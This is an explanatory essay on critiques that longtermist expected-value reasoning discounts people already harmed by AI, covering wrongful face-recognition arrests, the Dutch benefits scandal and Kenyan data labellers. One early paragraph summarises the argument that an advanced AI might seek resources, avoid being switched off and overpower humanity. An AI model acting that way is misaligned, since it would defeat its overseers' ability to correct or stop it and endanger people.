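# Critiques that longtermist expected-value reasoning devalues the present victims of AI

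## Longtermism, expected value and the people harmed by AI now

Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people have. Many longtermists regard advanced artificial intelligence as the gravest threat to that future, and some conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe matters more than almost anything else people can do today. Their critics, many of them scholars of AI ethics, object that this reasoning treats people AI has already harmed as negligible. The dispute often mixes arguments about moral philosophy with arguments about who gets money, attention and legal protection, though settling one need not settle the other.

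### Expected value and the far future

The reasoning that critics attack relies on expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a rescue team can either save one person from a flooded house with certainty or drive to a failing dam, where it has a 1% chance of saving 200 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. If each life saved counts as 1, the house has an expected value of 1 and the dam has an expected value of 0.01 × 200 = 2. Someone who always maximises expected value drives to the dam, even though the person in the house will drown and the team will almost certainly save nobody.

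A team that faced this choice a thousand times would save about 2,000 people by always driving to the dam and 1,000 by always going to the house. That is the most intuitive argument for the rule, but it is weaker when the choice comes only once. Under the rule, saving more people can always make up for a smaller chance of success, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving 200 million people has an expected value of 200 lives. The person in the house counts as one, just as each of the 200 does, and much of the dispute is over whether that is enough.

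Longtermists usually start from three premises: future people matter as much as people alive now, there could be a great many of them, and acts today can affect whether they live and how well. On the second premise, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill write in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species.

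Their paper defends strong longtermism, which is more demanding than ordinary longtermism. It holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Thornley separates an axiological version, about how good our actions are, from a deontic version, about what we should do. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for instance because she thinks we have duties to people we have wronged regardless of which act produces the most good. A longtermist who rejects both versions can still treat the far future as one priority among several, so an objection to strong longtermism may not apply to her view.

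Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, because few other events would so clearly have lasting effects. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with given resources. Effective altruists first became known for funding cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries, such as malaria nets, and many still fund them.

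Nuclear weapons and pandemics had already killed people in large numbers, so AI was not an obvious candidate for the top of the list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the case for it in the 2000s, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide public. The argument is that people may one day build systems that outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system would pursue whatever goals its training had produced. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system whose goals conflicted with human interests might overpower humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI of this kind within the next century at about one in ten, against one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war. These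 were his own rough judgements, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) ranked misaligned AI with engineered pathogens among the worst threats of extinction. It also warned that AI could entrench a single set of values for an extremely long time.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on discrimination, labour exploitation, surveillance and other harms of AI systems already in use. It grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. In *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the field's best-known papers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. AI safety is research and advocacy centred on preventing catastrophic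 harm from advanced AI.

The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are slightly misleading. Longtermism is itself an ethical position, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary*, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for anyone police arrest because of it. They find the labels "near term" and "long term" no better, because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and a loss of control over AI could do serious damage within a decade. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI systems should count as safety research, including work on bias and privacy. They acknowledge that, in practice, safety researchers and organisations often treat those topics as marginal.

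Many safety researchers are not longtermists. Bristow and colleagues list the belief that longtermism and effective altruism drive the whole field as part of a stereotype that they argue against. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill great numbers of people within twenty years has reason enough to work on the problem without considering people not yet born. An agenda-setting 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite, defined the subject without reference to future generations, as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real-world systems.

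The stereotype has some basis. Bristow and colleagues themselves describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas the ethics agenda gives priority to those who carry most of society's burdens. But they trace many of the quarrels between the two communities to a factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents they cannot control, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Two people who give present victims the same moral weight can therefore still disagree completely about priorities.

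### Three cases of present harm

In this dispute, present victims are identifiable people whom AI systems or their production have already harmed. Three cases show how much the harms differ in scale and in how directly software caused them.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded cell. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented him, describes what led to the arrest. After a thief took several watches from a shop in 2018, officers sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned Williams's expired driving-licence photograph as a possible match. The officers showed that photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had not been in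 the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the same video. A detective then applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate how weak the match and the line-up were as evidence.

Williams's was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest involving face recognition. Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000 on 28 June 2024, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The settlement also bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on a face-recognition result alone and requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to get a warrant. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* reports three known wrongful arrests of this kind in Detroit, all of Black people.

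The national count is small but probably too low. The ACLU listed Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after Maryland police relied on a false facial recognition match, as the fourteenth known case in the United States. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Fox News, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group on policing, knew of at least 16 by September 2026. Nobody can count the cases in which police kept their use of the software out of the file, as the ACLU says they did with Williams.

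Angela Lipps of Tennessee also belongs to this group, and her case shows how hard it can be to say what the software did. Police arrested her in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited, and she remained in custody until Christmas Eve. West Fargo police had run a fake identity card through the face-recognition service Clearview AI, which returned Lipps as a lead, and they passed the lead to police in Fargo. Sottile reported for CNN, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, that Fargo's police chief admitted his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo police also submitted the surveillance photographs. Lipps sued for $10 million in September 2026. In her complaint, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she says she spent the months in Tennessee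 while the authorities there resolved alleged probation violations unrelated to the fraud. The false match started the prosecution but may not explain all her time in jail.

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved far more people. Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded the entire allowance back. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned over it on 15 January 2021.

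Software caused only part of the harm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described a self-learning model that the Dutch tax authority had used since 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, with the applicant's lack of Dutch citizenship as one of the factors. Officials who checked the high-scoring applications could not see why the model had picked them. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. But officials and courts then read the law as requiring families to repay the full sum over a small mistake, and human investigators opened some of the most damaging inquiries because they suspected particular childminding agencies. A fairer model would have spared some families but would not have changed the ruinous repayment rule.

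The third case concerns the making of an AI system. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, to label text describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI had begun sending the passages in November 2021. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. Employees told *Time* they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Sama stopped the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

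OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would detect such material and keep it from ChatGPT's users. The Kenyan workers were therefore harmed by work meant to make a product less harmful to others, so their case is hard to classify as solely an ethics or a safety issue.

### A short chronology

- 2003: Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste", which argues from the number of possible future lives that reducing existential risk should come first for utilitarians.
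- 2013: Nick Beckstead completes a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future, with a remark about saving lives in rich and poor countries that critics will later quote against the movement.
- 2014: *Superintelligence* makes AI the best-known existential risk.
- 2018: *Gender Shades* documents racial and gender disparities in commercial face-analysis software.
- 2020: Detroit police arrest Robert Williams in January; Ord publishes *The Precipice* in March; Gebru leaves Google in December after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.
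- 2021: Greaves and MacAskill issue their working paper on strong longtermism, and the philosopher Émile Torres attacks longtermism in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*.
- 2022: *What We Owe the Future* appears in August; in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a leading funder of longtermist causes, collapses.
- January 2023: *Time* reports on the Kenyan labellers.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, publishes an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. It gathers over 30,000 signatures, and other researchers object, as Bristow and colleagues recount, that it neglects harms the industry is already causing.
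- May 2023: Heads of the leading AI companies and many researchers sign a one-sentence statement that places extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- April 2024: Gebru and Torres publish their paper on "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven ideologies, longtermism among them, that they say drive the race to build general AI.
- June 2024: Detroit settles with Williams.
- 2025: Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for closer integration between research on social harms and research on catastrophic ones.
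- November 2026: A federal judge in Kentucky lets Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had him arrested after a false match, and holds that the constitution forbids arrests on an uncorroborated AI conclusion alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

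## How astronomical stakes make present harms look small

The three cases of present harm involve tens of thousands of people. Longtermists compare harms on that scale with the loss of all possible future lives, which they estimate to number anywhere from a hundred trillion to figures with more than fifty digits. For anyone who accepts such estimates and maximises expected value, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the present harms.

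### Bostrom's estimates

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He observed that stars are heating empty space and that an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with good lives. He put about ten trillion (10^13) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, and supposed that computers built around each star could carry out 10^42 operations a second. A human brain carries out perhaps 10^17. Dividing the supercluster's total of 10^55 by 10^17 gives 10^38 simulated people at any one time, so each century of delay loses about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 a second. If the calculation instead assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and no simulated people, the loss is still over 10^13 potential lives a second.

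Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Losing the future altogether is far worse than starting it late, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause would last years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so he says a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. He simplifies the utilitarian's instructions to "Minimize existential risk!" He thinks much the same follows for anyone who adds up welfare across people without discounting lives because they come later or because many others exist.

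Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom gave a lower estimate that excludes space settlement. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives. His other estimates are 10^34 years of biological life in the reachable universe and 10^54 years of experience for minds running on computers, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

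To explain why these totals matter, he quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the war that kills everybody also prevents all later history.

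On the lowest estimate, Bostrom writes, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least "a hundred times the value of a million human lives", or 10^8 lives. In a second illustration, he gives the figure of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being correct and cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He values that cut at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives, but the correct total is 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, makes a different error and values the first cut at 10^10 lives instead of 10^8. Kessler (2024), in the critique *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, quotes the second illustration with its incorrect total. Correcting that total multiplies it by ten billion but does not change the conclusion, and neither would a correction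 of the same size in the other direction.

Bostrom says one might argue from these figures that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. He proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and he grants that there are other moral ends. In the FAQ, he considers whether we should help people in need now instead, and replies that the easy answer, and perhaps the correct one, is to do both. But in the 2013 article he warns that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". People who work on present harms such as wrongful arrests could fairly wonder whether he counts their work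 among those projects.

### Beckstead's four assumptions

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) supplied much of the argument that multiplying people by years gives a measure of value. His thesis is that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He asks the reader to imagine a computer program that takes in a possible history of the world, divides it into long periods, scores each period by how well things go in it, and combines the scores into a value for the whole. Under four assumptions, combining the scores is close to adding them up.

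Additionality is the assumption that a period in which people live good lives in a well-organised society goes better than a period in which nothing of value happens. Without it, a future with no people might be no worse than a flourishing one, and extinction would be bad only for those who died in it or whose lives it spoiled. Additionality therefore conflicts with a strict person-affecting view, on which failing to create a happy person is no loss. Beckstead thinks such views give obviously implausible answers about extinction. A moderate version, which gives extra future people a fraction of the normal weight, weakens his argument only slightly, because at a tenth of the weight, 10^16 lives still count as 10^15.

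Period Independence means that what one period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods. Beckstead imagines world leaders who decide to build an asteroid defence, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a large and very happy civilisation, now in an unreachable part of the universe, planted life on Earth long ago. He thinks it would be odd for the leaders to care less about the asteroid because the universe has already had so much good in it. If each additional life were worth a little less than the one before, they would have a reason to care less, and the billionth year of civilisation might add almost nothing. Some philosophers also value the overall shape of a history, such as whether things improve. Beckstead replies that survival would probably improve that shape too, since the best times may lie ahead.

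The third assumption, Temporal Impartiality, is that a benefit does not count for less because it comes later. Beckstead illustrates it with another of Parfit's examples, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either 10 or 110 years from now. Economists who discount future welfare at 5% a year would count the earlier injury as more than a hundred times worse. At that rate, a world whose population and welfare never changed would be worth only about twenty times its present annual value, even if it lasted for ever. Discounting therefore reduces the estimated value of the far future more than any doubt about space travel could.

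Under Risk Neutrality, an uncertain future is worth its expected value. Beckstead assumes at least a 1% chance that our descendants survive for a billion years and, if they do, at least a 1% chance that they settle other stars and last for 100 trillion. Together these give a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 trillion years, or ten billion expected years of civilisation. Without settlement of other stars, a 1% chance of a billion years gives only ten million. Nearly all the expected future therefore comes from a possibility that he needs to give only a 1 in 10,000 chance. He concedes that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis lead to fanaticism, and says he has no solution.

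Beckstead's conclusion is narrower than his dissertation's title suggests. He uses "important" and "better" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world in general. He leaves open how the far future compares with special obligations or issues of justice, and says he does not have great confidence in the thesis. Someone could accept all four assumptions and still hold that the Dutch state was obliged to repay the families it had wronged before spending anything on asteroids.

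### Greaves and MacAskill's price comparison

Greaves and MacAskill argue from what a given sum of money could buy. They use another researcher's six scenarios for the size of the future. The smallest, in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, contains 10^14 future lives. The largest, with digital minds throughout the Milky Way, contains 10^45. Because these numbers are so far apart, the largest scenario given any probability tends to determine the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives.

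"The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24, and uses that as its main figure. It also runs the argument on a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which assumes that people never settle space or create digital minds.

Their benchmark for the near future is malaria nets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would do for the far future if spent on reducing each of three risks.

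| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

For the AI figures, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, well below the 1–10% that they say experts tend to give. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would cut existential risk by 0.001 of a percentage point, or 10^-5, so $100 would cut it by 10^-12. Multiplying 10^-12 by 10^24 gives the trillion lives in the table.

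On the restricted estimate, only AI safety work beats malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on its cost-effectiveness, whereas they call the asteroid case the most scientifically robust of the three. So on the most cautious view of the future, their conclusion depends on the numbers with the least evidence behind them. The margin for error is wide, though. The estimate of 100 lives for AI safety work is 4,000 times the 0.025 for nets, so nets would match it only if $1 billion averted one AI catastrophe in 400,000 instead of one in 100.

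Kessler makes the common criticism that space colonisation and transhumanism, the hope that people will outgrow their biological bodies, are central to longtermists' calculations. Both are central to the largest totals. But Greaves and MacAskill claim that their argument works without either, and it does when the restricted estimate is combined with their own AI figures.

Greaves and MacAskill's axiological strong longtermism, a thesis about value, makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today. The first is that every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, which begins at some distant date, such as a century from now. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. If the first claim is true, Greaves and MacAskill say, one can find the near-best options by "focussing in the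 first instance only on far-future effects". Someone dividing a large budget could then draw up a shortlist without considering the next hundred years, when everyone AI has harmed so far will live and die.

Greaves and MacAskill apply their claim only to how a society or a person spends money that could go to any cause, and to how people choose careers. It does not cover, for example, a detective's decision whether to arrest someone on a face-recognition match. Their proof that far-future effects determine the best options also excludes any option that does net harm in the near future, though an option that harms some people and helps more could still qualify. They deny that near-future benefits are small in absolute terms, and say only that the available far-future benefits are many times larger. They argue separately that people also ought to act on this ranking of options.

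### The Dutch families and a millionth of a percentage point

In the first of Bostrom's two illustrations, 10^16 lives are at stake and the risk of extinction falls by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. This reduction is worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or 100 million. In practice, that means a one in 100 million chance of saving all 10^16 lives, and otherwise no effect.

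The Dutch benefits scandal affected an estimated 26,000 parents. If each parent is treated as a separate family, and the harm to each family is generously counted as the loss of a whole life, preventing the entire scandal with certainty would be worth 26,000 lives. The cut in risk, worth 100 million lives, would still be about 3,800 times more valuable.

The table below shows how much this depends on the inputs. The middle column uses Bostrom's cut of 10^-8, and the columns beside it use Greaves and MacAskill's figures for spending $100 and $1 billion on AI safety.

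| Lives at stake | Risk cut by 10^-12 | Risk cut by 10^-8 | Risk cut by 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive today) | 0.008 | 80 | 80,000 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 10^16 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 billion |
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 10^16 | 10^19 |
| 10^52 | 10^40 | 10^44 | 10^47 |

If only people alive today count, Bostrom's cut in risk is worth 80 lives, and the Dutch families outweigh it by more than 300 to one. The cut in his example therefore outweighs the families only if future people count. A cut of 10^-5 would outweigh them even without counting future people, because it would be worth 80,000 lives, against 26,000 families. The dispute would then be mainly about whether anybody knows how to reduce the risk by that much.

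A tenfold change in the population changes the expected benefit as much as a tenfold change in the probability. But no probability can be higher than one, so raising it from 10^-8 can increase the benefit by a factor of at most 10^8, while the population estimates differ by a factor of up to 10^38. If a sceptic thinks 10^-8 is absurdly optimistic and substitutes 10^-30, the expected benefit with 10^52 lives at stake is still 10^22 lives. To avoid the conclusion, she has to reject the largest population estimates, refuse to act on such small probabilities, or deny that anyone can tell which actions reduce the risk.

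The size of the present harm, by contrast, makes hardly any difference. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a cut of 10^-8 is worth 10^16 lives. If the 26,000 families were 26 million, or everyone now alive, they would still come to less than a millionth of that. Each person still counts equally, and their suffering looks small only because it is compared with the interests of so many future people.

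### "Mere ripples" and "rounding error"

Critics of longtermism often quote a remark that Bostrom made before he published any of these sums. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) was explaining why people are badly prepared for threats to the whole species. He listed familiar dangers, including earthquakes, Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, and said that humanity had learned to handle such dangers by trial and error because they had happened many times. He acknowledged that these events are tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, because they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness or determined the species' long-term fate.

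Earlier in the same paper, he said that calling a risk "endurable" does not make it acceptable or less than very serious, and he described a decade-long Nazi-style regime as endurable and extremely horrible. He repeated the "ripples" remark in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), a short piece for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine. In the 2013 article, he made a similar point with a graph of world population on which the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible.

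*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, points out how much does not count as existential under this scheme, including the enslavement of vast numbers of people. This follows partly from the definition, since an existential risk has to threaten humanity as a whole. But Bostrom's claim about total suffering goes beyond the definition and is hard to accept as worded. A world war adds immense suffering, which is slight only as a share of everything that anyone has ever felt. His claim about humanity's fate is also doubtful, because a few lines later he dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic explosion, and governments built that bomb to fight the Second World War.

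The phrase "rounding error" was in print by August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about an effective altruism conference at Google. His Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, reported that multiple attendees had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with preventing an AI apocalypse. Matthews also went through Bostrom's figure of 10^54 life-years, in a passage that Scott Alexander quoted and disputed in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Another reply, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, had a section headed "Global Poverty is Not a Rounding Error". Bostrom does not use the phrase in *Astronomical Waste* or when he sets out the sums in his 2013 article.

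The attendees were talking about poverty, and Matthews, who reported their words, was a critic of the movement. Writers who apply the phrase to Robert Williams or the Dutch families are making their own inference from Bostrom's arithmetic, though only a small one.

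## What critics mean by devaluing present victims

In all of these sums a living person counts for as much as anybody else, yet critics say that longtermists devalue the living. Torres told Farsight, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, that longtermism "minimises and trivialises current-day suffering" because longtermists expect the future to be astronomically larger than the present. Other critics say that longtermists ignore, discard or erase people. Those verbs can stand for at least four claims:

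- A present victim has less worth in herself than a future person has.
- She has equal worth, but she comes last when money and time are short.
- She gets help only in so far as helping her improves the future.
- People who rely on the longtermist method will overlook what happened to her, because the method has no place for it.

Evidence for one of these senses of "devaluing" may not be evidence for another. The case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for thirty hours after a false face-recognition match, is useful for testing each one.

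### Less worth

Comparing one present victim with one future victim tests whether a donor gives present people less worth, because the numbers are equal. Suppose a donor can spare one man thirty hours in a cell, either Williams in 2020 or a stranger in 2320, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. A donor who prefers the stranger because he lives later treats Williams as worth less.

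Longtermists explicitly reject that preference. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield (2021) calls people of all generations moral equals and says that date of birth matters no more than race, gender or nationality. He was defending future people, but the principle applies to Williams as much as to the stranger.

Karpf, a critic of longtermism, ranks people by when they live. His essay *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* proposes a discount rate on "the moral worth of (imagined) future humans", so that we owe more to people fifty years away than to people 750 years away. He puts the moral worth of people already dead at effectively zero. MacAskill uses an example much like Parfit's, in which someone leaves behind broken glass that cuts a child a century later. Karpf replies that plenty of other people could have picked the glass up in that time. That is a reason to spread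 the blame more widely, but it doesn't make the child's cut any less bad.

Karpf's main complaint is that longtermists feel free to neglect injustice today because its victims "matter no more nor less" than people living millennia from now. Torres makes a similar point in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), with a choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other slightly raises the chance that 10^14 people will come into existence. Greaves and MacAskill treat a cut in extinction risk of a millionth of a percentage point as equal in value to a million lives. Torres says they would therefore have to toss a coin to choose between the buttons.

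The million living people have full weight in this example, but Torres rejects the assumption that creating a person is as good as saving one. On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything by never being born, so weighting merely possible people equally with Williams gives him less than he is due. A longtermist cannot answer this by repeating that all people count equally, because the dispute is over whether possible people belong in the comparison. The objection does not apply to the stranger in 2320 if he will exist whatever the donor does. He can be harmed as Williams was, and a person-affecting view gives no reason to count his thirty hours for less.

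### Last in the queue

Strong longtermists accept something very like the claim that present victims come last. To show this, a critic needs only a case in which helping someone like Williams competes with reducing extinction risk and a longtermist recommends reducing the risk. Greaves and MacAskill do so when they compare malaria nets with AI safety work, at least where their estimates hold. Current Affairs also quotes them as writing that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". A donor who followed this advice would choose a grant that kept Williams out of jail over one that did only the same good for the far future, but if the grants' far-future effects differed, Williams would hardly ever change the decision.

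Most of what Torres wrote in 2021 belongs under this heading. In the *Current Affairs* essay, Torres asks readers to choose between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10^23 people who might one day live in the Virgo Supercluster. That percentage is ten billion people, so a longtermist should choose to benefit them. The poor lose because there are fewer of them, and nothing in the example suggests that a longtermist thinks each poor person matters less.

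Torres sometimes infers more from a ranking than it supports. In a 2020 interview, Greaves said that someone who wants to do the most good has a case for moving resources from rich countries to the global poor, but that "something else may be better still". Torres presents this as a second endorsement of Beckstead's view that saving a life in a rich country may be more important than saving one in a poor country. But Greaves was ranking causes, and in the quoted words she did not compare the lives of rich and poor people. In the *Aeon* essay *Against longtermism*, Torres likewise infers from Bostrom's phrase "mere ripples" that, on Bostrom's view, we ought not to worry much about a future disaster on the scale of AIDS or the Holocaust if humanity would survive it. A reader of Torres's short 2021 book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, objected to the same inference there,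 writing that "some things are bigger than other things" and that the smaller ones can still be bad. The reader added that someone who has to choose does more good by dealing with the bigger one.

Gebru brought this criticism to a wider audience in a Twitter thread against longtermism and the field of AI safety, in which she quoted the *Aeon* essay. The thread grew out of a dispute over comparisons between sentient AI systems and disabled people. One effective altruist replied that people should of course work on the present harms of technology too. Another thought this reply conceded too much, believing that critics vastly overstate those harms. This commenter would have been very surprised if any credible cost-benefit analysis rated these harms above poverty, factory farming and existential risk.

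Only one of those three rivals concerns the far future. At the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill use for malaria nets, the $300,000 that Detroit paid Williams would save 75 lives. An effective altruist who never looked beyond the next ten years might therefore still decline to fund lawsuits like his. Longtermist reasoning makes his case an even lower priority, but critics who blame longtermism entirely overlook that it already ranked low on ordinary cost-effectiveness.

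Putting Williams last is also different from being willing to harm him. Torres often treats the two as the same, for instance in claiming that on Bostrom's figures it would be right to sacrifice billions of living people for a minute cut in existential risk. Bostrom's calculation compares the value of two outcomes, and it takes a further moral premise to conclude that anyone may kill to bring one of them about. The short book is largely about that further step. Its best-known example, which Torres took from the mathematician Olle Häggström, is a nuclear strike that destroys Germany because of a less than one-in-a-million chance that someone there is building a catastrophic weapon. Häggström raised the case as a warning and otherwise speaks favourably of longtermism. Belfield replies that critics have long raised such cases against every theory that judges acts by their results, and that a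 longtermist need not hold such a theory. That is fair, but a longtermist who does hold one still has to answer the objection.

### Useful to the future

Kessler makes the fullest case that longtermists value the living for what they contribute. He argues that as longtermists give the future more importance, they sort people alive today by their "temporal significance" and value the present only for its power to produce future effects. A billion lives can then be worth no more than a set of rules for AI or an investment in reusable rockets. As evidence of this sorting, he cites Beckstead's passage on rich and poor countries.

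The "only" is too strong. Suppose police are about to arrest two innocent men, and a donor can stop just one of the arrests. Thirty hours in a cell would reduce either man's welfare by one unit. Stopping the first arrest would also bring 50 units of expected benefit to later generations, and stopping the second would bring 5. The totals are 51 and 6, so she stops the first. She has counted both men's suffering directly and equally, but she would have made the same choice without counting it, because it adds 1 to each total. Kessler is right that she chooses between the men by their usefulness, but wrong about what she thinks has value.

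The size of the future alone does not commit a longtermist to ranking present victims against each other. She must also believe that helping one person rather than another has different effects centuries from now, and that she can tell which effects are larger. If she doubts either, she can put present victims last as a group without ranking them individually. To show that longtermists do rank them, a critic would need texts or grant decisions in which longtermists chose between equally needy people based on these long-term effects.

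The settlement in Williams's case affected other people by changing how Detroit police may use face recognition. Civil-rights lawyers also care whether a case will protect others, and a client may well be glad of it. But it would be much harder to defend leaving Williams in the cell on the grounds that his release would set no precedent.

### No place in the sum

A man stuck in a broken lift for thirty hours in January 2020 might have suffered exactly as much as Williams. Anyone who adds up welfare would enter the same number for both. But police had wronged Williams, so he could demand compensation from the city and an account of how it happened, while the man in the lift may simply have been unlucky. To show that the method leaves something out, a critic needs pairs of cases like this, with equal suffering but different histories, rather than a very large population estimate.

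Kessler looks at history on a larger scale. He draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who thought that the idea of steady human progress turned its victims into debris and left them out of the story. Kessler suggests that historians resist longtermism by recovering the pasts of such victims. One of his examples is the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where the work of enslaved people enriched All Souls College, Oxford. A donor who looks only at future consequences will ask what a grant to Oxford researchers could achieve, but not where the university's wealth came from. In Kessler's view, longtermists therefore lose sight of why some people are so exposed to harm while others are in a position to plan humanity's future.

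Karpf also complains that longtermists think nothing of the past and everything of the future. If the dead have no moral worth, as Karpf says, the obvious correction is to give the distant future less weight too. His remedy would not satisfy Kessler, who wants old injustices to count for more.

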